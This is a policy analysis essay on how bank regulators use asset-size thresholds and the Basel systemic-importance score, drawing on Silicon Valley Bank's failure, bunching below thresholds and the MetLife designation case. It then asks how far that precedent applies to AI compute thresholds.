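The old rules required a ratio of at least 100 percent. SVB would have had about 91 percent in December 2022, a shortfall of $8 billion, and 83 percent in February 2023, a shortfall of $14 billion. The old rules would also have made SVB subtract unrealised losses from its capital, reducing its main capital ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 percent, still well above the minimum.

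SVB's size would not have brought it under either of these two requirements, which even before 2018 applied only to companies with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. SVB would have faced them because of its foreign exposure, which had little to do with its failure. The Federal Reserve adds that SVB might have kept that exposure below $10 billion to avoid them. The old $50 billion threshold would have mattered more for stress tests. SVB would have faced these tests from 2020 under the old rules, but its first Federal Reserve stress test under the new rules was due in 2024.

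An extra $14 billion would have covered only about a tenth of the $140 billion that customers withdrew or were expected to withdraw in two days. The old requirements could have helped mainly by forcing the bank to act earlier. According to RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the review said that tougher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient. The Federal Reserve (2023) acknowledges in its preface that its staff wrote with hindsight and under time pressure.

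### Lighter rules or poor supervision?

The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (September 2023) reached a somewhat different conclusion. It emphasised the bank's concentrated customer base, rapid growth and failure to control the resulting risks. Davis Polk, a law firm with many banking clients, reads the report as blaming the 2018 law only for weaker supervision while SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. The firm argues that tightening the rules for all banks above $100 billion would therefore be a serious mistake. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* also disputes that the 2018 law was to blame.

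Good evidence supports this view. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its problems, but it failed before they delivered the agreement. Some of the stricter rules also wouldn't have addressed SVB's weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* points out that the limit on exposure to a single counterparty doesn't restrict exposure to a single industry.

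But the thresholds also affected supervision. In 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the asset threshold for moving a bank to its large-bank supervisors from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed SVB's move by at least three years. Scheduled supervision hours for SVB fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, while the bank grew. After the move, its supervisory team expanded from about 8 people to 20. The supervisors could have acted sooner under existing rules, but the higher threshold left a fast-growing bank with a smaller and probably less experienced team.

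That team also used a poor proxy for stable funding, the ratio of "core deposits" to total assets. Core deposits exclude large fixed-term deposits and money that brokers bring in, because depositors tend to withdraw these quickly. SVB looked safe by this measure, but most of its deposits were in large accounts that deposit insurance didn't fully cover, so its customers had a strong reason to withdraw at the first sign of trouble.

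Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wrote in his cover letter to the Federal Reserve (2023) review that the failure had systemic consequences "not contemplated by the Federal Reserve's tailoring framework", the system of four categories. Congress had judged that a bank of this size might not need the stricter rules, yet its failure caused trouble at other banks.

### The Basel score

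Regulators use a score instead of a single size threshold to identify global systemically important banks among the largest international banks. The Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, designed the score. It gives equal weight to five categories, each with one or more indicators. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, lists the weights.

Most indicators are a bank's share of the total for a sample of large banks, in hundredths of a percentage point:

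Indicator score = bank's value / sample total × 10,000

In a hypothetical example from the Bank for International Settlements, a bank has €2 trillion of exposures (roughly, its assets plus some off-balance-sheet commitments) and the whole sample has €80 trillion. The bank's size score is therefore 2,000 / 80,000 × 10,000, or 250. The table applies this score to two invented banks of equal size. Bank A mostly lends to households in its own country, and Bank B trades worldwide.

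| Category (20 percent each) | What it covers | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 250 | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on and debts to other financial firms, and securities the bank has issued | 60 | 240 |
| Substitutability | Services other firms would struggle to replace, such as payments and safekeeping of assets | 40 | 300 |
| Complexity | Derivatives traded outside exchanges, among other things | 20 | 260 |
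| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts in other countries | 30 | 250 |
| Final score (average) | | 80 | 260 |

A bank counts as globally systemic at 130 points, according to the Bank for International Settlements. Bank A is below the cutoff. Bank B is in the second of five "buckets" (230 to 329 points) and must hold extra capital equal to 1.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for risk). This surcharge ranges from 1 percent in the lowest bucket to 3.5 percent in the highest. A bank that scored points only for size would need a size score of 650, or €5.2 trillion of exposures in this sample, to reach the cutoff.

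The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* notes that the published results include supervisors' judgements as well as the scores calculated by the formula. The committee caps the substitutability score at 500. A bank that looks after a huge share of the world's securities might score 1,500 in that category, and the cap would reduce what this adds to its final score from 300 points to 100. The cap keeps one specialised service from dominating the total, but it understates the importance of a bank that few others could replace.

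The score measures each bank's share of the sample total, so the threshold doesn't become outdated as banking grows. If every bank in the sample doubled its derivatives, no score would change. But the score also can't detect a danger that rises at all large banks together.

### Does size capture enough?

The Office of Financial Research, the part of the US Treasury that studies financial stability, argued in *Size Alone is Not Sufficient to Identify Systemically Important Banks* (2017) for using several factors, because two banks with the same assets can pose very different risks to the system. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Bank Size Not Enough to Measure Its Systemic Risk* uses a traffic analogy in which a truck can do more damage than a car, but an alert trucker on an empty highway is less dangerous than a distracted motorist outside a school.

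The Cleveland Fed's *Sizing Up Systemic Risk* (2017) found that size largely explains which banks are designated as systemically important, although the other criteria add some banks that size alone would have missed. This is compatible with the Office of Financial Research's conclusion, because a proxy can classify most banks correctly and still misclassify a few important ones.

A more detailed definition also takes more work to apply. The Kansas City Fed's *How Should Bank Supervision and Regulation Be Tailored* compares two definitions of community banks, which are generally small and traditional. One uses a threshold of $10 billion in assets, and the other also considers location, business model and concentration. The two definitions differed by about 2,000 banks in the 1980s but now differ by only 204. The Kansas City Fed concludes that simple thresholds may offer the best balance,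 despite their flaws.

The Basel score wouldn't have identified SVB either. A bank of its size would score only about 25 for size in the hypothetical sample, and the score has no indicator for uninsured deposits or losses from rising interest rates. Like total assets, the score mainly estimates how much damage a failure would do rather than how likely the bank is to fail. The Kansas City Fed points out that small banks may fail more often, because they depend on one region or industry.

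### Staying below the line

If crossing a threshold is expensive, more banks than expected should be just below it, a pattern researchers call bunching. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small* (2022) describes an early case involving the Community Reinvestment Act, which requires regulators to examine whether banks serve their local communities. Banks bunched just below a $250 million threshold between 1996 and 2004, but not between 1986 and 1993, before the threshold existed.

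The Cleveland Fed looked for the same pattern around the Dodd-Frank thresholds, using quarterly figures from 2016 to 2023. Before the 2019 change, about 75 percent of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. Some of this imbalance is natural, since there are more small banks than large ones. But the imbalance shrank after the Federal Reserve removed the $50 billion threshold, and banks began to bunch at around $90 billion, just below the new one. Banks also bunched below $250 billion, but less strongly.

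Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, used bunching to estimate the cost of regulation. A bank that limits its growth to stay below a threshold gives up profit, so its choice shows roughly how expensive it expects the rules to be. In a working version of the study, they estimated that the rules that begin at $10 billion cost banks 0.41 percent of annual profits, and that those that began at $50 billion cost another 0.11 percent. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the total was $4.16 million a year, enough to pay 52 compliance officers.

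The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Trouble With Bright Lines in Financial Regulation* presents the full $4.16 million as the cost of crossing the $50 billion threshold. The Cleveland Fed attributes only about $1 million of it to that threshold and the rest to rules that already applied to banks with $10 billion in assets. The correct figure makes the bunching below $50 billion more striking, because banks apparently held back growth to avoid a fairly small cost.

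Banks still grow past asset thresholds despite bunching. Five banks grew past $100 billion after the 2019 change, compared with four before it in the period studied. Some banks wait until they can cross a threshold in one large jump, and Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016) mentions anecdotes of banks crossing the $10 billion threshold through a big merger.

Business can also move to firms below a threshold. The Durbin Amendment to Dodd-Frank limits the debit card fees that banks with more than $10 billion in assets can earn from customers' payments. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (2026), financial technology companies therefore work with smaller banks, which can still collect the higher fees. Each partner bank stays under the threshold even if the business as a whole becomes large.

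The Basel score creates a different incentive, because banks report year-end values for most of its indicators. A bank can lower its score by reducing its derivatives in December and rebuilding them in January. Suppose a bank with a score of 236 has €30 trillion of derivatives, out of €800 trillion across the sample of banks. Derivatives make up one fifteenth of the score, so the bank could reach 229 by cutting them by €8.4 trillion, or 28 percent. Its surcharge would fall from 1.5 to 1 percent, which would lower its capital requirement by €5 billion if it had €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets. This example doesn't measure how often banks do this. Averaging the indicators over the year would make a brief reduction much less useful.

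### MetLife's challenge to a judgement

For companies that aren't banks, Dodd-Frank relies on judgement. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of American financial regulators, can designate such a company as systemically important after considering a list of factors. In December 2014 it designated MetLife, the country's largest life insurer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* says that FSOC based the designation partly on potential losses to firms that dealt with MetLife. The Chamber, a business lobby, supported MetLife's legal challenge.

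In March 2016 federal judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded the designation. Her opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), explains that FSOC had published definitions of the statute's key terms years earlier and then ignored or abandoned two of them. FSOC had considered what would happen if MetLife got into serious financial trouble, but not how vulnerable MetLife was to it. The judge called the process "fatally flawed", according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016). She also objected that FSOC hadn't considered the costs of designation, as Hughes Hubbard's *Risk Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2016) explains. The government appealed but settled in January 2018, according to *MetLife Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, an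 encyclopedia entry on the case.

A bank with $260 billion in assets could not have made MetLife's argument, because the law didn't require anyone to estimate the bank's chance of failure. FSOC could consider more of the factors that make a company dangerous, but it had to defend its reasoning in court and follow its published definitions. An agency held to its own definitions has a reason to publish as little guidance as possible, which would leave companies less sure how they will be judged.

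### Raising and indexing the thresholds

Inflation lowers a fixed asset threshold in real terms. The $10 billion threshold for debit-card fees covered about 80 institutions when Congress enacted it and now covers about 130, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. Some thresholds adjust automatically. The Community Reinvestment Act's upper limit for small banks, which is tied to consumer prices, rose 2.51 percent to $1.649 billion for 2026 (RegAlert's *Agencies Release Annual Asset-Size Thresholds Under Community Reinvestment Act Regulations* (2025)).

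Two banking associations want something similar for the 2019 categories. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge Fed to modernize regulatory tailoring thresholds* (2026) reports that they asked the Federal Reserve in June to raise the thresholds to account for inflation and economic growth since 2019, and then to index them. At an illustrative nominal growth rate of 5 percent a year, the $100 billion threshold would now be about $141 billion. A bank with $120 billion in assets would then leave Category IV even if its business had not changed.

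The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed a much larger change. It would raise the threshold for its own heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. According to KPMG, this would reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to 8. Inflation can't explain a fourteenfold increase, so the proposal reflects a different view of which banks need closer supervision.

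Regulators are also revising the rules for banks above the thresholds. In March 2026 they withdrew a set of 2023 proposals and issued new ones, with comments due by 18 June (Debevoise, 2026). According to a Federal Reserve fact sheet (2026), one change would make the capital of banks with $100 billion to $700 billion in assets better reflect their ability to absorb losses. The Federal Reserve also proposed changing how it calculates the capital surcharge for the largest American banks and how it measures some of the indicators used in that calculation.

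### How far the precedent applies to AI

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* presents the $250 billion bank threshold and the AI threshold of 10^26 operations as the same kind of device, one that compares a quantity with a fixed value and subjects firms above it to more scrutiny. The report calls the use of thresholds in AI policy "nascent". It doesn't examine how well the banking experience transfers, so the rest of the comparison here is inference.

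Total assets and training compute are both single figures that a regulator can use without understanding everything inside the bank or the model, and both are related to how much damage a failure could do. The Kansas City Fed defends asset thresholds on the grounds that size tends to go along with the other features regulators care about. The case for compute as a first filter is similar.

Bank asset figures are more reliable than training compute figures, though. Banks report their assets every quarter under detailed accounting rules, and large banks have independent auditors. AI developers estimate their own training compute, and the European Commission accepts an error of 30 percent. A bank that wants to stay below $100 billion generally has to limit its growth, but an AI developer might be able to stay below a compute threshold by choosing favourable assumptions for its estimate. Bunching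 would also be harder to detect among AI developers, because few companies train models near the legal compute thresholds. Similarly, the Cleveland Fed didn't analyse the $700 billion threshold because only six banks were near it.

Compute thresholds also go out of date much faster than asset thresholds. At the 2.51 percent inflation used for the Community Reinvestment Act, prices take 28 years to double. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months. Inflation makes an asset threshold stricter because it gradually pushes banks over the threshold even if they haven't grown in real terms. With a compute threshold, efficiency gains also let capable models fall below it.

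The Basel score, like a basket of AI benchmarks, combines measurements into one number. But several of the Basel indicators measure ways a bank's failure can spread. If a bank owes other banks €300 billion, its collapse threatens them with losses. A model's score on mathematics questions has no such direct connection to harm. The Basel indicators also don't saturate as benchmarks do.

The closest AI parallel to MetLife's case is a model that the Commission designates individually under Annex XIII. European courts apply different law, but the model's provider could similarly argue that the Commission had ignored its own guidance or considered only how much harm the model might do. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations is in a weaker position, because it has to rebut a presumption.

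SVB's growth also shows the risk of giving firms a long time to comply. Its parent crossed $100 billion in June 2021 and failed 21 months later, before several of the stricter requirements took effect. In AI, developers could release several generations of models during a similar delay. The EU's rule that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks avoids part of this problem, though a regulator still needs staff who can assess the model.

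Bank regulators can check their measures against actual failures. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, investigators could look back at its size, deposits and liquidity to identify which measures had made it look safer than it was. But the Federal Reserve's review said that separating the causes was "quite difficult from a single event". AI regulators have some incidents to study, but no comparable record of catastrophes caused by models above and below a compute threshold. They could start one by recording every serious incident with the model's training compute, test results and safeguards.
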